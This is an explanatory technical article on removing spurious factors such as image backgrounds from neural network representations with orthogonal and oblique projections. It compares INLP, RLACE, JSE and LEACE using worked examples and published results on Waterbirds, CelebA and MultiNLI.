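# Removing spurious factors from neural representations with low-rank orthogonal projections

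## Spurious features and what an orthogonal projection does to them

Orthogonal projection edits a neural network's internal features by multiplying each feature vector by a matrix that removes the part lying along a few chosen directions. Machine learning researchers use it to address a common failure, in which a classifier relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data, such as the scenery behind an animal or the identity of a face, and then makes mistakes on data where that link is missing. The projection takes one line of linear algebra, and most of the difficulty is in knowing which directions to remove.

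### A bird classifier that relies on the background

The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. A standard network, trained to minimise its average error, scored 97.3% on average but had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, which is its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

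At each layer, a network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called the photograph's representation at that layer. Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, define a representation as a deterministic function of the input. The last step is usually a linear classifier, called the head, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

In Waterbirds, the bird is the causal factor because it determines the label, so it should keep predicting the label when the data change. The background is a spurious factor because it predicts the label in the training data without determining it. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) attributes such links to coincidence or an outside variable. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the classifier is later used on. In Waterbirds, the share of images with backgrounds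 that match the bird falls from 95% to 50%.

An environment is a source of data in which the spurious factor has its own distribution. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine cow photographs from two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. The difference suggests that pasture is not part of what makes an animal a cow. This inference holds only if the spurious correlation varies between environments while the useful one stays fixed, an assumption that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states explicitly.

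Removing background features from a representation can help only if the representation also encodes the bird. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether it does by training networks on several versions of Waterbirds and then evaluating them on images of birds against a plain grey background.

| Backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
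|---|---|---|
| Match the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Match 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Match 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network trained only on birds on grey. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's class scores were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, which is encouraging for methods that try to subtract one of them. However, the network in the bottom row had no background to exploit in training and still lost 20 points on real scenery, so the spurious link is probably not the only reason that backgrounds cause errors.

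These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but networks trained from scratch on simpler composite images behaved similarly. The finding did not extend to one extreme case, in which an easy digit always matched the label and the causal factor was a much harder picture of a car or truck. A projection cannot recover the causal factor if the network has not learned it.

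### What "causal" means in these papers

Papers on spurious features take much of their vocabulary from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would happen if someone changed a variable. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. Its diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A confounder is, roughly, a common cause of two variables. *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) examines several candidates for an exact definition. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a backdoor path from X to Y as any path that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Suppose a photographer's location determines both which birds turn up and what is behind them. Then background ← location → bird → label is a backdoor path that links background to label,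 although neither affects the other.

Papers often borrow causal terms loosely. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* that SeLop, their detector of manipulated faces, cuts a backdoor path from an unobserved confounder through the spurious factors to the label. But in their equations the label depends only on forgery traces and noise, so no arrow runs from the spurious factors to the label. The path that does exist has the same structure as the one in the photographer example.

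Even there, a statistician would block the path by holding the place fixed, for instance by comparing photographs from a single site. Deleting background directions stops the classifier from using the association but leaves it unchanged in the data. That may be all an engineer wants, but it doesn't show what causes the label. There is also some doubt about the direction of causation. Wang and Jordan assume that the image causes the label, because annotators look at an image before labeling it. A forged video, however, gets its label because someone manipulated it, and that same manipulation produces the traces.

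In practice, "causal" often means only "still predictive after the shift". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers on spurious correlations. They found that 126 (44%) judged a correlation by whether it generalises and 104 (36%) by its relevance to the task, with some overlap. Only 12 (4%) appealed to causation. In an example they give, the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so the correlation between them is dependable, but it is spurious in the statistical sense because neither causes the other.

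In real data too, a non-causal feature can keep a stable relation to the target. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt tested 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health and employment. In every task, models that used all available features did better in new domains than models restricted to causal features. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that in three of those datasets, many of the supposedly causal features had changed their relation to the target between domains, while many non-causal ones had not. When they reversed the sign of the non-causal link at test time in a simulation, the causal-only model did better.

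The reply seems right as a defence of the theory, but it is less helpful to someone with a new dataset, who can't tell in advance which features will stay stable. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, add that a feature can be stable across domains without being causally effective for the prediction. When a paper calls a direction causal, it is therefore safest to assume only that the direction kept predicting the label under the shifts tested.

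### The assumption about geometry

The approach assumes that the spurious factor occupies a linear subspace of the representation, meaning the set of all linear combinations of some chosen directions. The subspace's rank is the number of independent directions, and ideally a small rank is enough. The approach also assumes that this subspace is largely separate from the one that carries the causal factor.

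The first part appeared earlier in work on gender bias. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) describes the hypothesis that a linear subspace contains all the gender information in a set of representations. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) applies the same idea to concepts generally, splitting the space into a concept subspace and everything perpendicular to it. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes the second part, that every spurious direction is perpendicular to every main-task direction. Features with perpendicular directions can still be correlated. For example, the amounts of "water" and "waterbird" can rise and fall together across photographs.

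Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not divide up this way, since training could have mixed them or dropped one. They also note that the final layer of a binary classifier cannot use non-linear information about the spurious concept, which makes the linear assumption easier to accept there. The assumption is harder to defend in earlier layers, because later non-linear steps could still use any information that a linear edit leaves behind.

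Recent theory gives mixed support for assuming that concept directions are orthogonal. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives orthogonality from a requirement on behaviour. Suppose linear classifiers predict several yes-or-no concepts, and flipping concept i moves the representation along that classifier's weight vector w_i. If the flip must leave the prediction of concept j unchanged, then w_j · w_i = 0. A network that confuses birds with backgrounds fails this requirement, so the result describes networks that already handle unusual combinations and gives less reason to expect orthogonality in those that need repair. In *How to track your tangent space* (2026), concept directions are only approximately orthogonal, and concepts whose strengths are heavily correlated across the data can form non-linear structures.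 This exception matters here because a spurious factor is by definition correlated with something else.

### The projection

The representation is a vector of d numbers, and the chosen subspace has dimension r. The columns of the d × r matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, so Q^T Q = I. Multiplying a vector by P = QQ^T gives the part that lies in the subspace, and multiplying it by I - P gives the rest.

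Suppose a representation is x = (2, 1, 3) and the projection removes a single direction, q = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The extent of x along q is q · x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. The projection therefore subtracts 2q = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from x, which leaves (0.8, -0.6, 3).

The remainder has no component along q (0.6 × 0.8 - 0.8 × 0.6 = 0), so a second projection changes nothing. This holds for any Q with Q^T Q = I, because P² = QQ^T QQ^T = QQ^T = P, and therefore (I - P)² = I - 2P + P² = I - P.

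A second photograph with representation (5, 5, 3), which is x plus 5 times q, also projects to (0.8, -0.6, 3). If q is the background direction, the two photographs could show the same bird in two places, and no classifier can tell them apart after the projection. The kernel of I - P, the set of vectors it sends to zero, is exactly the subspace that Q spans. The background doesn't have to correspond to a single coordinate, and here the projection changes the first two together. It is also the smallest edit that removes the component along q, since, as *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* points out, an orthogonal projection moves each vector to the closest one in the remaining subspace.

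If a direction z does not have unit length, as with z = (3, 4, 0), the formula in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), x - (x · z / ‖z‖²) z, corrects for this by dividing by ‖z‖². The part removed is again (10/25) z = (1.2, 1.6, 0). *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses P for the matrix that keeps the wanted part, which is written I - P here. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) notes that P² = P defines any linear projection; an orthogonal projection is also symmetric.

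The same example shows why the subspaces need to be separate. If the bird's direction were (0, 0, 1), the projection would leave it unchanged. If it were (1, 0, 0), the projection would map it to (0.64, -0.48, 0), which has length 0.8, so removing the background would also remove a fifth of the signal's length.

### Keeping the old head or training a new one

Researchers can apply the projection while keeping the head frozen at the weights w that the network learned on unedited features. The score for x becomes w^T (I - P)x, which equals ((I - P)w)^T x because I - P is symmetric. Editing the features at the last layer is therefore the same as deleting the spurious part of the head's weights. With w = (1, 1, 1), the score for the example falls from 6 to 3.2. The size of such changes indicates how much a trained classifier relied on the direction, and *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery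 for Interpreting Language Models* uses removal for this kind of test.

The alternative is to train a new head on the edited features, as Holstege and colleagues do to build a corrected classifier. The new head can put more weight on the bird, but it can also use any background information that Q missed, because the background still predicts the label in the training data.

When accuracy improves after a projection and a new head, the projection may contribute little to the gain. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer, with no projection, on a small set of images in which the background had no link to the bird, and matched or beat the best methods of the time. Isolating the projection's effect therefore requires a comparison with a new head trained on the same data without the projection.

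### Two measures of success

Worst-group accuracy is useful because an average can hide failure on a small group. Sagawa and colleagues weight their average by each group's share of the training data, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data. A classifier that got all of them wrong would lose only about one percentage point of average accuracy.

The measure needs a stated baseline, because a gain of 20 points over "ordinary training" could mean a great deal or very little. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% with default settings, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and 6.7% after a single pass through the data, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 73.8%. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports 52.3% for training on a random subset. Group DRO, the remedy that Sagawa and colleagues proposed, minimises the loss on the worst group and needs group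 labels. It reaches 91.4% in a comparison in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025).

Papers on face forgery detection mostly report AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real one. Suppose two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two real faces score 0.5 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in three of the four fake-real pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector can rank a new dataset well and still label most of its real faces fake at the old threshold. AUC also pools all the groups, so it can be high even when the detector does poorly on a small group.

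### Choosing Q and checking it

The algebra above takes Q as given, but in practice Q has to be chosen from data in which the spurious and causal factors mostly occur together. Concept erasure methods, which edit representations so that a named property is no longer predictable from them, use labels for that property. Other methods use differences between environments, variance, or the classification loss alone. The choice then has to be checked separately, because I - QQ^T is a valid projection whether Q holds directions for the background, directions for the bird, or 32 random directions.

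## Finding the subspace from labels of the spurious factor

If the training examples have labels for the spurious factor, an obvious way to choose Q is to train a classifier to predict those labels and remove the directions it uses. In Waterbirds, each image would need a label for its background as well as its bird. Researchers developed several of these methods to remove gender information from text representations, so much of the early evidence comes from that work. The methods work less well when the spurious factor is strongly correlated with the task label, which is also when removing it matters most.

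### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the spurious label from the representations. Call its weight vector w.
2. Project w out of every representation, so that the classifier gives every example the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations, project out its weights, and repeat. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common label.

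One round is rarely enough because several directions can each partly predict the label. Each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones. These vectors, scaled to unit length, are the columns of Q, and applying all the rounds is equivalent to applying the single projection I - QQ^T. Ravfogel and colleagues correct a trained network by applying INLP to the head's input features and then retraining only the head.

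"Null It Out: Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection" tests INLP on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, using words that lean towards "he" or "she". A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small non-linear network still reached 85.0% afterwards, so INLP is best suited to the last layer, where only a linear classifier follows.

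### RLACE and the number of directions

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* replaces the repeated rounds with a single optimisation problem, in which the user fixes the number of directions k in advance:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(y_n, θ^T P x_n)

Here y_n is the spurious label of example n, θ is the weight vector of a linear classifier, and P is any orthogonal projection that removes k directions. θ is chosen to minimize the loss, and P to maximize it. The best k is the smallest one for which the classifier fails to predict the spurious label.

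Projection matrices are awkward to search over because the average of two of them is usually not a projection. The practical, relaxed version, RLACE, searches the larger set of symmetric matrices with a fixed trace and eigenvalues between 0 and 1, which does contain such averages. It alternates between gradient steps on θ and on P.

INLP can remove more directions than this because each round removes the direction that best predicts the label, which is not always the one whose removal best prevents prediction. Suppose the spurious property is y = 0.5a + b, where a and b are independent features with variances 4 and 1. The best predictor has weights (0.5, 1), so INLP removes that direction. The remaining combination, 2a - b, still has a correlation of about 0.51 with y, so a second round removes it too, and nothing is left of this two-dimensional space.

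For linear regression, the optimal direction to remove is the vector of covariances between the features and y, here (2, 1). Removing it leaves a - 2b, whose covariance with y is 2 - 2 × 1 = 0, so one direction is enough.

When the label has two values, the covariance vector points along the difference between the two groups' average representations. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes removing only that direction. On word vectors, this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. But INLP scored better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

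The difference between INLP and RLACE also appears in a test on short biographies. The task was to predict each person's profession from representations from BERT, a pretrained language model, after gender had been removed from them. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Removal from frozen BERT features | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
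| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| RLACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |

Removing 100 directions with RLACE did much less damage than removing 100 with INLP, so the damage from INLP depends on which directions it removes as well as how many. When BERT had been fine-tuned to predict professions, removing INLP's 100 directions lowered profession accuracy by only 0.1 points.

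### When the spurious classifier uses task features

INLP and RLACE define the spurious subspace as the directions that predict the spurious label. In biased data, the causal factor also predicts that label. If nearly all waterbirds appear over water, webbed feet are good evidence of a water background, so a background classifier will probably use them.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when it does not improve the classifier's accuracy. They assume that the task and the spurious factor occupy separate coordinates, and that the spurious coordinates alone predict the spurious label perfectly. They also assume that the classifier maximises its margin, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example. (Logistic regression approaches such a classifier after long training on separable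 data.) If the task coordinates can also separate the examples nearest the boundary by spurious label, the classifier will give the task coordinates some weight, because this widens the margin.

Suppose, for example, that each image has two coordinates, one for the bird and one for the background, and that positive values mean "water" in both. The background coordinate alone classifies every background correctly, with a margin of 1. Weighting the bird and background equally increases the margin to its maximum of 1.41, so INLP removes the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) instead of the background direction (0, 1).

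| Image | Before (bird, background) | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Landbird on land | (-1, -1) | (0, 0) |
| Landbird on water | (-1, 3) | (-2, 2) |
| Waterbird on land | (1, -3) | (2, -2) |

The two common kinds of image now have identical representations, even though they show different birds. In the rare kinds, the bird coordinate is always the negative of the background coordinate, so no later projection can remove one and keep the other. Kumar and colleagues prove in general that later rounds cannot undo such mixing. They also show that each further round normally shrinks the representation, so enough rounds can destroy all its information.

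The proofs show that damage occurs but not how large it is. In experiments on one synthetic and three text datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the task features as the correlation grew, until the task classifier did no better than chance. When they started from classifiers that did not use the spurious factor, INLP left them either using it or less accurate. A drop in accuracy after INLP is therefore weak evidence that a network relied on the removed property.

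A variant of INLP may reduce the problem. For fair classification, Ravfogel and colleagues train each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen task class, so that gender becomes unpredictable among nurses, for example, as well as in the data overall. The task label is constant within a class, so the classifier can't use it to predict the spurious label. But task features may still vary with the spurious factor within a class, for example if the waterbirds photographed at sea were mostly different species from those photographed on land.

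### Joint Subspace Estimation

Holstege and colleagues also use the task label to address this problem. Their method, Joint Subspace Estimation (JSE), estimates the spurious and task subspaces together, assuming they are orthogonal.

The basic step of JSE fits two logistic regressions to the same representations, one predicting the spurious label with weights w_sp and the other predicting the task label with weights w_mt. JSE minimises the sum of their losses under the constraint w_sp · w_mt = 0. It enforces the constraint by replacing w_mt with (I - w_sp w_sp^T / ‖w_sp‖²) w_mt, so ordinary gradient descent can be used.

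The constraint discourages the spurious regression from using task features, because any direction it uses is unavailable to the task regression. In the example above, spurious weights of (0.71, 0.71) would leave the task regression with only the direction (0.71, -0.71). Both common kinds of image would then score zero on the task regression, so the total loss would be high.

If either subspace has several dimensions, one pair of directions is not enough, since w_sp may still contain parts of task directions that JSE has not yet found. The algorithm therefore uses two nested loops:

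- **Inner loop.** Fit the pair of regressions, project out the task direction, and fit again. Continue until the newest task direction fails the tests described below. The latest spurious direction is then perpendicular to every task direction found so far.
- **Outer loop.** Test that spurious direction. If it passes, add it to Q, project everything in Q out of the original representations, and restart the inner loop with the task directions restored. If it fails, stop.

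JSE then applies I - QQ^T to all representations and trains a new head. The order of the loops seems to matter little. On Waterbirds with 90% matching backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 87.8% with the standard version and 87.1% with the loops swapped. Keeping only the task subspace, instead of removing the spurious one, gave 86.9%.

### The two statistical tests

To test a candidate unit vector v, JSE reduces each representation z to the single number v · z and fits logistic regressions on that number. It accepts v as a spurious direction if v · z predicts the spurious label better than a constant guess does and better than it predicts the task label. Task directions must meet the same two conditions with the labels exchanged. INLP already used the comparison with a constant guess to decide when to stop. The comparison between labels is new, and it keeps a bird direction from entering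 Q merely because birds and backgrounds are correlated.

Each test works with the difference d between two cross-entropy losses on the same example, such as the loss for the spurious label minus the loss for the task label. JSE averages d within each of the four combinations of task and spurious label, then takes the plain mean of the four averages:

- d̄ = (d̄_1 + d̄_2 + d̄_3 + d̄_4) / 4
- estimated variance of d̄ = (1/16) Σ s_g² / n_g

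s_g² is the variance of d in group g, and n_g is the group's size. The test statistic is d̄ divided by its standard error, the square root of d̄'s variance. The paper's formula divides by the variance itself, which looks like a mistake because the result would not follow the standard normal distribution that the test assumes. JSE computes the statistic on validation data and uses a 5% significance level.

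Weighting the groups equally is important. If 90% of backgrounds match the bird, a direction that encodes the bird type also predicts the background well on a simple average over images. With equal weights, the mismatched images count for half of the result, and the bird direction predicts the wrong background for those images. Holstege and colleagues found that a version with simple averages did worse on Waterbirds when the correlation was high.

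The comparison between labels can still give the wrong answer if one label is much easier to predict. For example, backgrounds might be so easy to recognise that even a bird direction has a lower loss for the background than for the bird. JSE allows for this with an offset Δ, which is zero by default. A simple choice for Δ is the gap in loss between the first spurious direction and the first task direction.

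### How well JSE works

Holstege and colleagues compared JSE with INLP, RLACE and LEACE, a closed-form method that provably stops any linear classifier from predicting the spurious label. They trained on data with spurious links of various strengths and tested on data with none, using four datasets:

- **Toy data.** Each example is a vector of 20 normally distributed numbers. One number determines the spurious label and another the task label, apart from some noise, and the two have correlation ρ.
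- **Waterbirds.** This is the bird dataset described earlier.
- **CelebA.** These are photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious factor is sex.
- **MultiNLI.** These are pairs of sentences. The task is to say whether they contradict each other, and the spurious factor is whether the second one ends in "!!".

For the last three, they fine-tuned a standard network (ResNet-50 for images, BERT for text), compressed its last-layer features to 300 or 100 dimensions, applied each removal method and trained a new head. The table gives worst-group accuracy when ρ = 0.9 in the toy data and the labels agree on 90% of examples in the others.

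| Method | Toy data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 68.4% | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 47.1% | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| RLACE | 52.3% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 51.0% | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 80.3% | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

JSE did much better than the other methods on the toy data and both image datasets. On Waterbirds, all three older methods did worse than removing nothing. When the training backgrounds matched the birds only half the time, every method in the table scored between 87.3% and 87.6%, so the older methods were not faulty in general.

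The errors on Waterbirds follow the pattern in the small example above. With no removal, accuracy was 98.4% for landbirds on land and 77.5% for landbirds on water. After RLACE, it was 57.4% and 92.9%. RLACE reversed the bias, so the common images became harder to classify than the rare ones. INLP and LEACE had the same effect to a lesser degree.

The toy data favour JSE because the two directions are perpendicular, although JSE was only slightly worse when Holstege and colleagues set them at 75°. The experiment is still useful because the right answer is known. JSE kept the task feature, while the other methods removed at least part of it. INLP became worse with more training data. This makes sense because a larger sample makes it easier to detect that the task feature predicts the spurious label, and INLP removes any feature that does. JSE, by contrast, had more trouble separating the two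 features when the sample was small and the correlation high.

Unlike on the other datasets, JSE has no clear lead on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues say it performs similarly to LEACE and RLACE, which is fair for average accuracy (79.9% for JSE, 79.8% for LEACE and 78.3% for RLACE). But LEACE's worst-group accuracy was 4 points higher than JSE's at 90% agreement, and about the same at 80% agreement. They suspect that fine-tuning BERT makes the spurious and task features overlap. If so, JSE's assumption fails where the network has mixed the two, and the extra work of separating them brings little benefit.

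They also tested the methods on a model where removal should not reduce accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT only on pairs without "!!", so its task classifier should not rely on the punctuation. They then fitted each removal method on data both with and without "!!" and applied it to this model. Only JSE did not reduce accuracy, and the other methods reduced it more as the correlation in their fitting data rose. A method that removed nothing would also pass this test, so the result is evidence that JSE does little harm, but evidence that it removes the right thing has to come from the other experiments.

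One of those is hard to interpret. Holstege and colleagues applied the methods directly to the pixels of CelebA photographs, with smiling as the stated main task and glasses apparently as the spurious factor. They describe it as a success that JSE mainly altered the smile. Either the description swaps the two labels or JSE removed the task feature.

### Comparison with reweighting and rebalancing

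Group DRO, rebalancing and subsampling instead use labels for the spurious factor to change how much each training example counts. Rebalancing draws examples so that each combination of labels appears equally often, while subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. Just Train Twice, which needs spurious labels only for validation, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

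Holstege and colleagues applied all of these methods to the last layer of the same fine-tuned networks, so the methods can be compared more directly than usual. The table again shows worst-group accuracy at ρ = 0.9 or 90% agreement.

| Method | Toy data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 80.3% | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |
| Rebalancing | 73.9% | 87.6% | 77.9% | 68.8% |
| Subsampling | 74.3% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 65.1% |
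| Group DRO | 68.4% | 85.9% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.3% | 74.9% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

Their conclusion that JSE matches or beats these methods except when the correlation is very high is stronger than their results support. Rebalancing matched JSE on Waterbirds and beat it by about 4 points on CelebA and 5 on MultiNLI. At 95% agreement, rebalancing led by 3 points on Waterbirds and 5 on CelebA. In a CelebA experiment with two spurious factors, sex and glasses, removing both with JSE scored 78.7% on the worst group defined by sex and 69.0% on the worst group defined by glasses. Rebalancing scored 79.4% and 78.7%, though one of the groups defined by glasses had only 30 test images.

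A plausible explanation for JSE's clear advantage on the toy data is that it removes the spurious feature itself, so the feature's relationship to the task label at test time doesn't matter. Rebalancing removes the correlation between the two labels, but the underlying features can remain correlated within each group.

JSE may also have an advantage when few examples are labelled for the spurious factor, because it can estimate Q from those examples and then train the head on the whole dataset. With 500 images labelled this way, it had a higher average worst-group accuracy than rebalancing on both image datasets, but with 1,000 or 1,500, rebalancing was better on CelebA.

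Last-layer retraining on balanced data is another strong competitor, and the table includes only approximations of it. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, tested it on Waterbirds and got a worst-group accuracy of 91.3%, against 88.8% for group DRO, 80.8% for Just Train Twice and 79.0% for ordinary training. They did not test JSE, which scored 83.3% in the original experiments at 95% agreement, the level in the standard dataset. The training set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but someone who only wants a more robust classifier should probably try rebalancing or last-layer retraining first. JSE's main advantage is that it produces an explicit subspace, which a researcher can examine or remove from other representations.

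### Directions from text prompts

Vision-language models make it possible to describe the spurious factor in words instead of labelling each image. CLIP, for example, represents images and captions in the same space and can classify an image by finding the closest caption. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023), Chuang, Jampani and colleagues encode phrases that describe the spurious factor, such as "a photo with a water background", and project their directions out of the representations of the captions that name the classes. They then adjust the projection so that captions differing only in the background, such as a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water, have similar representations. A successor, *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023), gets its descriptions from a language model and removes the directions from the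 image representations. These methods take little work, but the user or the language model has to identify the spurious factor. They may also inherit the problem that Kumar and colleagues describe. CLIP was trained on real captions, in which water and waterbirds often occur together, so its direction for "water" may contain some "waterbird".

### Changing the network during training

The methods so far edit the network's features after training. Deng and colleagues instead add a penalty during training. One version penalises alignment between two directions: the difference between the average representations of the classes, and the difference between the average representations with and without the spurious attribute. This is similar to JSE's perpendicular subspaces, but it did not help in a single run on CelebA, where ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 38.3% without the penalty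 and 37.8% with it.

A likely reason is that the spurious direction also reflects differences between classes. In Waterbirds, most photographs over water show waterbirds, so the average water photograph differs from the average land photograph in its bird as well as its background. The single projection along the difference in group averages, described earlier, has the same weakness. The main version of the penalty avoids this by working within each class. It penalizes the squared distance between, for example, the average waterbird on water and the average waterbird on land. In the same CelebA run, this raised worst-group accuracy to 61.1%. The gain was smaller over three runs, from 43.9% to 54.6%.

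Deng and colleagues also tested the penalty by training a new head on the biased data. A network trained with group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% with its own head but only 40.7% with the new one, about the same as after ordinary training. Adding the penalty raised accuracy with the new head to 64.1%. Much of the spurious information remained, since a linear classifier could still identify sex with 72.2% accuracy, down from 92.5%. The penalty also removed information about related attributes. For example, accuracy at recognising lipstick fell from 88.4% to 67.8%. Deng and colleagues did not compare the penalty with LEACE or other methods that edit representations, so it is unclear whether training with the penalty works better than applying a projection afterwards.

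## Orthogonal and oblique projections

JSE assumes that the spurious and causal subspaces are orthogonal, and the projection I - QQ^T leaves the causal factor unchanged only if they are. An oblique projection can remove the same spurious subspace but map what remains onto a different subspace, which might preserve the causal factor. Whether this helps depends mostly on what is done to the head after the projection.

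### The cost of an angle

Let c and s be unit vectors for the causal and spurious directions, and let t be the angle between them, so that c · s = cos t. Removing s turns c into c - (cos t)s. The squared length of the result is 1 - cos²t = sin²t.

| Angle between the directions | Squared length of c that remains |
|---|---|
| 90° | 100% |
| 75° | 93% |
| 53° | 64% |
| 30° | 25% |

The 53° row matches the earlier example, in which a bird direction of (1, 0, 0) kept a length of 0.8. Holstege and colleagues set the two directions in their toy data at 75° and found JSE only slightly worse. This was a mild test, because at that angle the projection removes only 7% of the squared length.

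Shortening the causal direction does not necessarily lose information, because a new head can compensate with larger weights. An oblique projection can also do this rescaling. In two dimensions, with spurious direction s = (0.6, 0.8) and causal direction c = (1, 0), the map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ - 0.75x₂, 0) sends s to zero and leaves c unchanged. The orthogonal projection keeps only 0.8x₁ - 0.6x₂. Multiplying this by 1.25 gives x₁ - 0.75x₂, so the oblique projection enlarges the noise along with the signal.

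### What linear erasure requires

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what an edit must do to hide a concept from every linear classifier. Write the edited features as Px + b, where x is the representation and z is the concept label. (An orthogonal projection has P = I - QQ^T.) They prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier can predict z from the edited features better than a constant guess, under any convex loss.
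- The edited features have the same average for every value of z.
- Every edited feature has zero covariance with z.

The second condition implies the first. A linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score at the group's average representation, and with a convex loss, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that average score. If all groups have the same average representation, a constant guess therefore does at least as well as any linear classifier.

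Let Σ_xz be the covariance matrix of the features and the concept z. The covariance of the edited features with z is PΣ_xz, so erasure is exact if and only if PΣ_xz = 0, meaning that the kernel of P contains every column of Σ_xz. This condition determines which directions P must delete, but not how P acts on other directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* uses a single projection along the difference in group averages, which therefore erases a two-valued concept exactly, although the paper did not prove this.

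Exact erasure can still damage task information when the spurious and causal factors are correlated. In the toy data, the directions of the spurious feature s and the task feature m are perpendicular. If their correlation is 0.9, m also covaries with the spurious label, so Σ_xz points along (1, 0.9) instead of (1, 0). This direction is only 48° from the task direction, and removing it leaves only the combination m - 0.9s of the two features.

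The combination m − 0.9s is uncorrelated with s in the training data, but it depends negatively on s in test data where m and s are uncorrelated. When both features are positive, m exceeds 0.9s only 53% of the time, close to LEACE's 51.0% on these data. A head that relies on the combination therefore performs only slightly better than chance on the kind of example that was common in training. The same algebra explains why the older methods did worst on the common images in Waterbirds. Holstege and colleagues also found that they could still partly reconstruct the spurious feature after LEACE on uncorrelated test data.

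### The smallest edit is usually oblique

Many projections satisfy PΣ_xz = 0, and LEACE chooses the one that moves the representations least in mean squared distance. Let μ be the average representation and Σ_xx the covariance matrix of the features. The whitening matrix W = Σ_xx^(-1/2) rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let Π be the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_xz. Then the LEACE edit is:

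x - W⁻¹ΠW(x - μ)

(If some directions have no variance, pseudoinverses replace the inverses.) For a concept with two values, Σ_xz reduces to one vector g, and the formula becomes:

x - [g^T Σ_xx⁻¹ (x - μ) / (g^T Σ_xx⁻¹ g)] g

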